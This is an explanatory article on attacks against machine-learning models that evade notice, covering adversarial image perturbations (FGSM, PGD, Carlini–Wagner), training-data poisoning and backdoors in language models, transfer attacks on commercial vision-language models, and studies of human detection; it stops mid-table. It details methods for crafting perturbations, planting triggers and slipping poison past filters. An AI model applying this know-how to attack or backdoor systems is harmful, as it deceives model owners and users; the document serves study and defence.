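# Attacks on machine-learning models that people and detectors fail to notice, and the defences against them

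## What makes an attack on a machine-learning model hard to notice?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning models and of the defences against them. Some attacks are obvious. Microsoft shut down its Twitter chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it had begun to post racist remarks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) classifies this as poisoning by the chatbot's users. Other attacks depend on going unnoticed. An attacker may change the pixels of a photograph too slightly for the eye to detect, put an instruction on a web page where only a language model will read it, or slip a few hundred documents into a model's training text. If nobody notices the attack, the model's owner has no incident to respond to, and the usual security cycle, in which defenders study an attack and fix the vulnerability, never starts.

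### How a model learns

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and outputs numbers, such as a score for each possible label. A language model takes in a passage of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next.

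A training program sets a model's weights. It takes a batch of examples from a training set and computes a loss for each, a number that is large when the model's output is far from the right one. If a photograph is labelled "dog" and the model gives "dog" a probability of 2%, the loss is high. The program then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight were increased slightly. It adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch until the loss has nearly stopped falling.

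Training adjusts a model's weights to fit the examples it is given, without checking whether they were supplied in good faith. Anyone who supplies examples therefore has some influence on the finished model.

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so developers often take an existing model and train it further on a smaller dataset, which is called fine-tuning. The long first stage, pretraining, uses far more data than anyone could check by eye. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a language model of 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens, which would take a person more than a thousand years to read, even reading day and night.

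### Two points of entry

An attacker can act before a model is finished or while it is in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks partly by when they happen.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to a finished model. An altered input that the model gets wrong but a person would still judge correctly is called an adversarial example. Researchers usually limit the change with a perturbation budget, such as a shift of at most 8 in each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. An instruction hidden in a web page also reaches the model through its input, but in that case the attacker adds text for the model to obey and need not change anything already on the page.

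In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples, and training on them corrupts the model. The supplier of a ready-made model can also tamper with its weights directly, and the damage may remain after a developer fine-tunes the model.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker first plants a behaviour in the model, usually through poisoned data, and later activates it by adding a chosen feature, called the trigger, to an input. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so typical evaluations can miss the backdoor, as Souly and colleagues point out.

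An evasion attack has to get past the monitoring of incoming traffic every time the attacker uses it, whereas poisoned training data has to pass inspection only once, before training. After training, there may be no suspicious documents left to find, and defenders may have only the model's weights to inspect.

### Two kinds of observer

An unnoticed attack has to change what the model does without being caught by the people and programs that check for problems. People inspect inputs as they arrive, samples of training data, and outputs. Programs check far more of the same material. Some score each document, some flag statistical outliers, and some track a model's accuracy over time. Recently, developers have also used language models to rate text (LLM judges).

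The changes that make an attack succeed also tend to make it easier to notice. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) formalises this conflict for spam, using a naive Bayes filter. The filter scores each word by the logarithm of its probability in spam divided by its probability in legitimate mail, and flags a message if its total score passes a threshold. A spammer can lower the total by adding words with negative scores or disguising words with positive ones. Each change has a cost, so the spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total under the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than getting through is worth. The cost accounts for the human reader, because a message too garbled to sell the product is useless to the spammer.

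Poisoning involves a similar trade-off. Biggio and Roli argue that poisoned examples must differ somehow from the rest of the training data, because otherwise they would have no effect on the model. Vassilev and colleagues note that cleaning a training set works better when the attacker controls a large share of it. But a person or a detector may still miss the difference, and evading one is weak evidence that an attack will evade the other.

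Image spam is a simple example of an attack that evades filters but is visible to people. From 2005, spammers put their message inside an attached picture, where text filters could not read it. When defenders began extracting text from the pictures, spammers added random noise to disrupt this. Any recipient could see the noise and still read the advertisement.

Changes to an image that are harder for a person to see can be easier for a program to detect. Biggio and Roli describe an experiment on the vision system of a humanoid robot called iCub, which recognised 28 kinds of object from their representation, the list of numbers that a network computes internally for an input. The researchers added a check that rejected any image whose representation lay far from those of the training images. The check worked against small perturbations, which no person would have seen. It failed against larger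 ones, which were closer to being visible, because the representation of the altered picture became indistinguishable from that of the object the attacker was aiming for, although to a person the picture still looked nothing like that object.

Each poisoned document in the study by Souly and colleagues broke off from ordinary text into gibberish, and a person who opened one would presumably find it odd at once. The documents were hard to notice because they sat among 260 billion other tokens. An attack can therefore go unnoticed because people looked and saw nothing wrong or because nobody looked, and these cases call for different remedies.

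### Measuring success and detection

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, though studies differ in what they count as an attempt. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor meant to make a model switch from English to German in response to a trigger. Their attack success rate was the percentage of texts generated with the trigger present in which the model switched. They also measured how often the model stayed in English with no trigger and with a similar but different one. These measurements help show how hard the backdoor is to notice, because one that activates by accident gives users a reason to investigate.

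The human detection rate measures how often people notice an attack. It is the share of altered items that study participants identify as altered. It means little without the false-alarm rate, because a participant who calls every item altered scores 100%.

A detection program's true-positive rate is the share of attacked items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) ran a spam filter over 10,075 of his own emails. The filter caught 99.80% of the 3,417 spam messages, missing about 7, and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the 6,658 legitimate ones, or about 4.

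All these numbers depend on what the attacker knew. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's weights and internal values, while one with black-box access sees only its inputs and outputs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, use "gray-box" for anything in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. Black-box access is still enough for practical attacks. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to produce an adversarial example, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the result on the real target.

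An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and a defence that has met only other kinds may look much stronger than it is. When Graham-Cumming padded spam with random words, 0.04% of the messages got through. He then sent 10,000 messages to a single user, tracked which ones arrived, and trained a second filter on the outcome. That gave him a small set of words that could carry spam past the first filter. (The attack was impractical, and blocking the remote images that reported back to him was enough to stop it.)

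Similarly, in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a new detector of malicious PDF files worked for only 0.025% of the files they tried, which they attributed to the detector's nonlinear design. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack suited linear detectors and was too simple for this one. Biggio and Roli's group then wrote an attack for nonlinear detectors, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that detectors of this type were vulnerable.

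### Why rare attacks are hard to screen for

Even an accurate true-positive rate can mislead when attacks are rare. Suppose a training set of 1,000,000 documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. Suppose also that a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
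|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Clean | about 9,998 | about 989,752 | 999,750 |
| All | about 10,223 | about 989,777 | 1,000,000 |

Only 2.2% of what the filter flags is poison, and 25 poisoned documents remain in the training set. The general rule, with p for the share of items that are poisoned, is:

share of flags that are correct = (p × true-positive rate) ÷ (p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

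Here p is 0.00025, so clean documents account for most of the sum even though the filter flags only a small fraction of them. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.02%, or one clean document in 4,400. Graham-Cumming's spam filter had an easier task because a third of his mail was spam. At the same two rates, it would flag about 600 clean documents in the million and nearly all of the 250 poisoned ones, so seven in ten flags would be false.

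How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged document. If the developer deletes it, the developer loses 1% of the clean data, which may be worthwhile. If a person has to review it, that person reads about 45 documents for every poisoned one and may not recognise the poison. Security analysts already do this kind of review. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passed its uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of those cases. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

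The 25 documents that the filter misses may be too few to do harm. But an attacker who knows that it misses one in ten can insert 2,500 and expect 250 to get through.

### From spam filters to language models

Spammers were slipping innocent words into their messages before researchers began studying the subject. In 2004 Graham-Cumming presented his attacks at a spam conference, and Dalvi and colleagues published an analysis of spam filtering as a game between classifier and adversary. Poisoning attacks followed in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008, against spam filters, which blocked legitimate mail after training on spam full of ordinary words. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of this work, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) correct the common belief that the field began in 2014 with attacks on deep neural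 networks.

The work behind that belief dates from 2013, when two groups independently found that they could use gradients to construct adversarial examples. Battista Biggio's group wanted to evade malware detectors, while Christian Szegedy's was trying to understand what image-recognition networks had learned. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer. They expected something meaningful, such as a different background or a change in the object's shape, but the changes were almost invisible. Biggio and Roli think this early work led to the misconception that an adversarial example should change the input as little as possible. An attacker who can change the input by up to a given amount has every reason to use the full amount to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

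In 2017 Gu and colleagues introduced BadNets, the first backdoor planted in image classifiers by poisoning. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. A careful look at the training data would have revealed both the patch and the false labels, and later work tried to eliminate both signs.

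Language models gave attackers new places to hide their attacks. Tekeste and colleagues describe a shift from small numerical changes to planted instructions and ready-made models that contain a backdoor. Pretraining data comes largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train models on.

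## How can a change too small to see alter a model's answer?

A model receives an image as a long list of numbers, and a change that is tiny in every number can still be large in total. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to such changes because they are too simple. They add up evidence in a nearly linear way, so an attacker can tamper slightly with every piece of it at once. Before that paper, some researchers had guessed that the networks had learned such irregular functions that pockets of error lay all around the correct answers.

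### Many small shifts in the same direction

The simplest image classifier works like a spam filter that adds up a score for every word. It multiplies each input value x by a weight w and sums the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a high score means "cat", and an attacker may shift each value by at most ε. Where a weight is positive, the attacker raises the value by ε, and where it is negative, the attacker lowers it by ε. Every one of these shifts pushes the score up, and together they raise it by

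ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, m is 0.01 and ε is 8/255 (about 0.031), the score rises by about 0.96. An average input contributes only 0.0003 of that. If the classifier turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a rise of 0.96 multiplies the odds by 2.6, so a 40% probability of "cat" becomes 64%.

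Random noise of the same size does far less, because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each shift has a random sign, the score typically moves by about 0.017, roughly a fifty-fifth as much. Goodfellow and colleagues found that random noise also did little when used in training. A network trained on randomly altered digits still misclassified 86% to 90% of their adversarial digits, about as many as a network trained without the noise.

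The total also grows with the number of inputs. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for larger classifiers, the same calculation gives a rise of 47. This overstates the effect, because models with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, but it shows why intuitions from three-dimensional space are unreliable here.

In one test, the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The shift was a quarter of the range from black to white, which is visible, although people can still read the digits easily. A much smaller shift changed the answer that GoogLeNet, a deep network, gave for one photograph. The size of that shift, ε, was 0.007, which matched the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

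### Measuring the size of a change

Nobody has a formula for what a person would notice, so researchers write the perturbation budget as a norm, a single number that an attack program can compute for the overall size of a list of changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms in common use. The l0 norm counts how many pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changed. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ (l-infinity) norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 8 out of 255 per pixel is an l∞ budget.

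Two changes to an image can be almost the same size under one norm and very different under another. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of 1.74, and turning one black pixel white gives 1.73. But the l0 norm, counted in pixels, is 1,024 for the first change and 1 for the second.

Carlini and Wagner say that none of these norms perfectly measures what people perceive. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, shows that two changes with the same norm can affect recognition very differently. Borji altered CIFAR-10 images heavily while keeping one network's answer the same. A second network, standing in for human viewers, still recognised about 49% of the altered images, but only about 15% when Borji instead added random noise with exactly the same l2 norm.

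A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points to a paper that reported 70% accuracy under shifts of up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, but had tried only a weak attack. An attacker allowed shifts of more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. Only tests on people can show whether they notice changes within the usual budgets.

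### Three ways to find the change

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, because the values pass through many layers, but its gradient does a similar job. Instead of adjusting the weights, as training does, an attacker holds them fixed and computes how the loss would change with each input value. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, then moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

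x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient with respect to the image. For a two-class linear classifier, this is the most damaging change allowed under an l∞ limit. For a deep network, it is an approximation that needs only one gradient calculation. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method on a photograph of a robin. VGG-19 identified the bird with 98% confidence, but chose a wrong category after pixel values changed by at most 4 out of 255. The method is useful for generating adversarial examples in large numbers, for instance to train a more robust model.

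A gradient computed at the original image may be a poor guide a little further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which pulls any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry and colleagues begin from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10 they took steps of 2 with a total allowance of 8 out of 255. Their target was a network that they had hardened by training it on adversarial examples:

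| Attack on the hardened network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient-sign step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

PGD is the standard way to estimate how badly a model can do when changes to its input are kept within a fixed limit. The estimate can be too optimistic, because a better attack might find failures that PGD missed. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were all close together. This suggests that more gradient-based searching would find little that is worse, though a rare and much worse perturbation could still exist.

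Carlini and Wagner asked a different question: what is the smallest change that produces a particular wrong answer? Their attack looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

while keeping every pixel within the valid range. ‖δ‖ is the norm of the change. The function f is zero or negative only when the model gives the label the attacker wants, and one of the best versions they found takes the highest score among the other labels and subtracts the score of the wanted one. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the search hardly alters the image and the attack fails. If it is too large, the search rushes towards the wanted label and makes a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c in their comparisons, with 10,000 steps for each, to find the smallest that worked.

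That is slow, but acceptable for an attack meant to find out how fragile a model is. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded against it on every image. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner changed an ImageNet classifier's answer by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a shift of 1 out of 255.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, ran all three methods on images from six datasets, limiting gradient sign and PGD to a change of 8 out of 255 per colour value. The mean squared errors correspond to a typical change per value of about 7.7 for gradient sign, 5.9 for PGD and 1.9 for Carlini–Wagner. Carlini–Wagner also left about a third of the values unchanged, while the other two changed nearly all of them. Its largest single change was slightly bigger than theirs because it minimises the l2 norm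 and does not cap changes to individual values.

### Is linearity the cause?

The linear argument shows that small changes can be enough to fool a model, but it does not establish that real networks fail for this reason. After more than a decade, researchers have not agreed on the cause.

Some measurements fit the linear account well. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version, on two datasets, and found that the score for the wrong label rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a radial basis function network, a strongly non-linear design that responds only to inputs near the points it has learned. It misclassified 55% of the adversarial digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%, where a more conventional network was wrong with 98% confidence. (Such networks generalise poorly,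 so they are not much use as a replacement.)

Other measurements fit the linear account badly. If the loss were linear within the budget, 20 steps of PGD would do no better than one gradient-sign step, but they do clearly better. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) built a tool that finds exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to the next along a line between two images. They used it to test the linear account's core assumption around test images and rejected the assumption on several networks.

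These results may conflict less than they seem to, because a path can cross many linear pieces with different slopes and still look nearly straight from end to end. Linearity probably explains why one quickly computed step does so much damage, but the rest needs another explanation.

### Patterns that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that adversarial perturbations work because they contain real information. A classifier trained for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that mean nothing to a person. A feature f is a function that turns an image x into a number. If the labels y are +1 and −1, a feature is useful when y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A useful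 feature that fails this test is non-robust, meaning that it helps classify ordinary images but an attacker can make it point to the wrong label.

To test the idea, they perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary network gave it a different label, then used that label as the correct one. A perturbed photo of a dog might be labelled "cat", so the whole training set looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photos. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing that helped it classify those photos.

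On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the relabelled images scored 63.3% when the new labels were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing. Gabriel Goh later showed that traces of visible features could account for a small part of that score. They explain the result of a second version of the experiment less well. In that version each class always received the same wrong label, so learning from the visible content would have lowered the network's test score, but it still scored 43.7%.

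They also ran the experiment in reverse, rebuilding the training images to keep only the features that a hardened network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy and some resistance to attack. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, and network design or image size alone cannot explain it.

I find no equally direct experiment behind the rival accounts, but this one shows only that some adversarial examples exploit useful patterns.

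Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions more broadly how useful non-robust features are. If they were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) concerns networks with random weights, which have not learned any features.

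The two kinds of feature may also not be fully separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that some small patterns that look meaningless by themselves are entangled with patterns people recognise.

### The shape of high-dimensional space

Several theoretical papers trace adversarial examples to the large number of dimensions in images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that the important number is instead the dimension of the region that a network assigns to a class. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, then every image, including every picture of a dog, lies close to some part of it.

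To explore such a region, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident that the image showed a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where each λ is the variance along one of D perpendicular directions. It equals 1 if all the variation lies along a single line, and D if the variation is equal in every direction. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the answer was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class it was about 10.

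They then worked out how this would affect distance in a simplified case, where the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions. Each dimension the region lacks adds one-sixth to the expected squared distance from a random image. For a region with few dimensions, the squared distance is about 500, close to the 512 between two random images. For a region with all 3,072 dimensions, it falls to about 50.

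Measurements on 18 networks agreed with the prediction. The more robust a network was, the fewer dimensions its regions had and the further random images lay from them. Even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions.

This is a correlation among existing networks, and nobody had trained networks to reduce the dimension and then checked whether they became more robust. High dimension may also be partly another measure of the fragility it is supposed to explain. If a very slight change makes a network classify random noise as a cat, the collected images are still almost random noise, so they vary in nearly every direction.

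A newer proposal is that adversarial examples can arise from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. With three concepts in two dimensions, for example, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so a push along one also moves at least one of the others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that this interference is enough to create adversarial examples in synthetic settings where they controlled it precisely. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and that changing robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they tested only the effect of robustness on superposition, so it remains open how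 much of the weakness of large networks comes from superposition.

### Why a change made for one model fools another

All three attacks need gradients, so they require white-box access to a model. But a perturbation computed on one model often fools another, even one with a different architecture or separate training data. This effect, called transfer, allows black-box attacks in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model. The target's owner then sees no long run of trial queries that might have revealed the attack.

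Under the linear account, a perturbation that fools one model can also fool another because its direction matters more than its exact values, and models trained for the same task learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. When a radial basis function network and the deep network were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time.

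Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer between models to non-robust features that the models share. They trained five architectures on deliberately mislabelled images made with the network ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images. Nakkiran designed perturbations not to transfer, and they taught a new network nothing useful, which also fits this pattern. Stevinson and colleagues offer the compatible explanation that models trained on similar data develop similar interference.

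A transferred attack is usually weaker than a direct one. Seven steps of PGD cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' hardened network from 87.3% on clean images to 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients. Accuracy fell only to 64.2% with gradients from an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% with gradients from a copy trained only on normal images. Attackers can compensate by aiming for a more confident mistake on the substitute, though this requires a larger change. Carlini and Wagner used this approach to transfer adversarial examples from an undefended network to one protected by defensive distillation.

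Recent work has turned to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Their makers often keep the weights private, so transfer is the natural way to attack them. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) studies attacks that send the target no trial queries. It reports that different models often rely on different visual details, but that the parts of an image that correspond to words in the text carry over better between models. Perturbations aimed at those parts transferred more reliably, including to commercial systems. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) also strengthens transfer attacks, and cites an earlier paper whose title reports a success rate above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

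*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from later commercial models, which the researchers queried through their ordinary browser interfaces. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, Google's Gemini 3.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described elephants in their natural surroundings when shown an altered picture of a pizza. Their descriptions of an altered picture of a buckle shifted towards a cat in a bathroom. These are selected examples without success rates, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. The paper's subtitle calls the method "response-guided", which suggests that the attackers may have used the models' answers as well as transfer.

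## Do people really fail to notice?

Papers on adversarial examples routinely describe their perturbations as imperceptible, and many offer a small perturbation budget as the only evidence. Liu and colleagues found that very few attack papers had tested the claim on people. In 2022 they published the first large study that did, covering 10 evasion attacks and 10 backdoor attacks from earlier papers. Participants spotted most of the altered images. Later studies have found attacks that people mostly miss, including some that work on current commercial models.

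### Twenty attacks and 1,526 questionnaires

Liu and colleagues sent their questionnaires to senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions and received 1,526 responses with about 30,000 judgements. Some participants saw each altered image beside its original and judged whether the two looked identical. Others judged single images after seeing three clean ones from the same dataset, and the rest judged single images without any comparison.

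| What participants could compare with | Altered images detected | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The original, side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% |
| Three clean images from the same dataset | 62.2% | 12.5% |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% |

People caught more altered images with no reference than with three, but their false alarms nearly doubled. Liu and colleagues took the higher detection rate as evidence against the belief that adversarial examples easily get past people who do not know the dataset. Without references, however, people were more likely to call any image suspicious and slightly worse at telling altered images from clean ones. The gap between the detection and false-alarm rates shrank from 50 percentage points to 44.

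The averages also cover very different attacks. In side-by-side comparison, participants detected 23.3% of the Carlini–Wagner images and 98.9% of those from a backdoor attack that adds a conspicuous square. With reference images, they detected 17.8% of the images from WaNet, a backdoor attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole picture, which is not far above the 12.5% of clean images they flagged by mistake. For evasion attacks that spread noise over the image, mostly with a budget of 8 out of 255, they detected 62.0% side by side and 49.4% with references.

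Backdoors that use noise as the trigger were easier to see, with detection rates of 70% to 80%. These attacks use stronger noise because the model has to learn the pattern during training, and a very faint pattern is hard to learn.

The image also affects how visible noise is. Noise was harder to see in detailed ImageNet photographs than in synthetic digits on clean backgrounds. Some clean images also look tampered with. Without references, participants flagged 48.8% of the clean images in MNIST-M, a set of digits laid over patches of colour photographs, but fewer than 5.5% of the clean ImageNet photographs. The researchers enlarged the smallest images to four times their original size, which may have made noise in individual pixels easier to see.

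The researchers also tried recruiting through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, but gave up. Workers there called about half of the pairs different, whether the two images were identical or unrelated. Without those control pairs, the researchers could have mistaken random clicking for a 50% detection rate.

### How large a change can people see?

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed each of 330 people five versions of the same ten bird photographs, one clean and four altered with perturbation budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. Participants almost always missed the smallest changes, but they detected most of the altered images at a budget of 4 and over 80% at a budget of 8. The design may have helped them, because they could compare the versions from memory.

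The changes that people missed were large enough to defeat an ordinary model. An undefended ResNet-50 classified 73.7% of clean bird photographs correctly, but only 0.15% after a white-box attack with a budget of 1. A version trained on adversarial examples classified 34.6% of clean photographs correctly and 27.8% after the same attack. Its accuracy fell to 4.6% only when the budget reached 8. This training can therefore force an attacker to make changes that people are likely to see.

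Transfer attacks on commercial models need larger changes. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* introduces M-Attack-V2, a transfer attack that alters one picture so that a model describes a different one. The researchers measured the attack's success on current models. To test whether people noticed the changes, they asked participants to label 50 images, half of them perturbed, as clean or perturbed.

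| | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images people detected | not tested | 27.4% | 42% |
| Clean images people wrongly flagged | not tested | 6.9% | 2% |
| Success on GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| Success on GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| Success on Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Success on Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

A language model judged whether each description matched the attacker's target picture. In a separate run at a budget of 16, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 60% on GPT-6 Astra. With 1,000 pairs of images instead of 100, it succeeded 53% of the time on Astra. Halving the budget to 8 eliminated about a third of the successes on Astra but almost none on Grok.

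People detected only 42% of these images at a budget of 16, while Redgrave and Czajka's participants detected over 80% at half that budget. The pictures, attacks and participants all differed. People also vary in how sure they need to be before they call an image altered, which changes the detection rate even if they see equally well. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

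d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means people cannot tell altered images from clean ones.

| Study | Detected | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% | 2.3 |
| M-Attack-V2, budget 16 | 42% | 2% | 1.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, with references | 62.2% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
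| Liu and colleagues, no reference | 67.9% | 23.7% | 1.2 |
| M-Attack-V2, budget 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.9 |

These values are rough because they pool many people and, for Liu and colleagues, many attacks, but they suggest that M-Attack-V2 at a budget of 16 is easier to see than its 42% implies. The participants could tell the images apart fairly well but were reluctant to call one altered. At a budget of 8, they had real difficulty telling them apart.

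The same researchers compared M-Attack-V2 with three other attacks by showing ten people 40 images each. They told participants that half of the images were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious, although all 40 were perturbed. Participants picked 32% of the M-Attack-V2 images and 84% of those from an attack called AnyAttack. Because participants had to pick 20 of the 40 images, the average was fixed at 50%, so these percentages rank the attacks by visibility but are not detection rates.

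### Large changes in the right places

Local patches were the most visible attacks in the study by Liu and colleagues, with a detection rate of 92.7% in side-by-side comparisons. But people hardly ever noticed the patches that Dutta and Zhang (2025) made in *IAP*, even though the method put no cap on the change to any pixel. Their program looks for a part of the image that influences the model and has enough texture to hide a change. It then adjusts the brightness of the pixels there while keeping their basic colour, and avoids large changes where people would notice them.

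Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning each viewed 20 pairs of images, with one clean and one altered image in each pair. They picked out the altered image in 4.2% of the pairs with the new patch, and in 94.5% of the pairs with a comparison patch made by projected gradient descent. Both patches covered 14% of the picture. Only the comparison patch had a cap on how much each pixel could change, set at 16, yet it was by far the easier one to see. Being harder to see did not make the new patch less effective. Its attack success rate on an ImageNet classifier was 99.5%, against 97.8% for the comparison patch.

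The study was small, and it could not measure a false-alarm rate because no pair was entirely clean. But the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The attack also used white-box access and computed a new patch for each image.

Unrestricted attacks do not have to stay close to the original image. They may recolour a wall or redraw part of a scene, as long as the result looks like an ordinary photograph. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on 346 people recruited online. Participants first had to pass tests of colour vision and comprehension, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two of six attention checks. Each person then rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), without seeing the altered images beside their originals.

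When an ordinary significance test finds no difference between two sets of images, that does not prove they look equally real. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which an attack passed only if there was statistical evidence that the average ratings of its images and of real ones were within 0.2 points of each other. None of the six attacks came close to passing.

| Attack | Method | Success on the model | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Altered images GPT-4o flagged |
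|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29% |
| SemanticAdv | colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89% |
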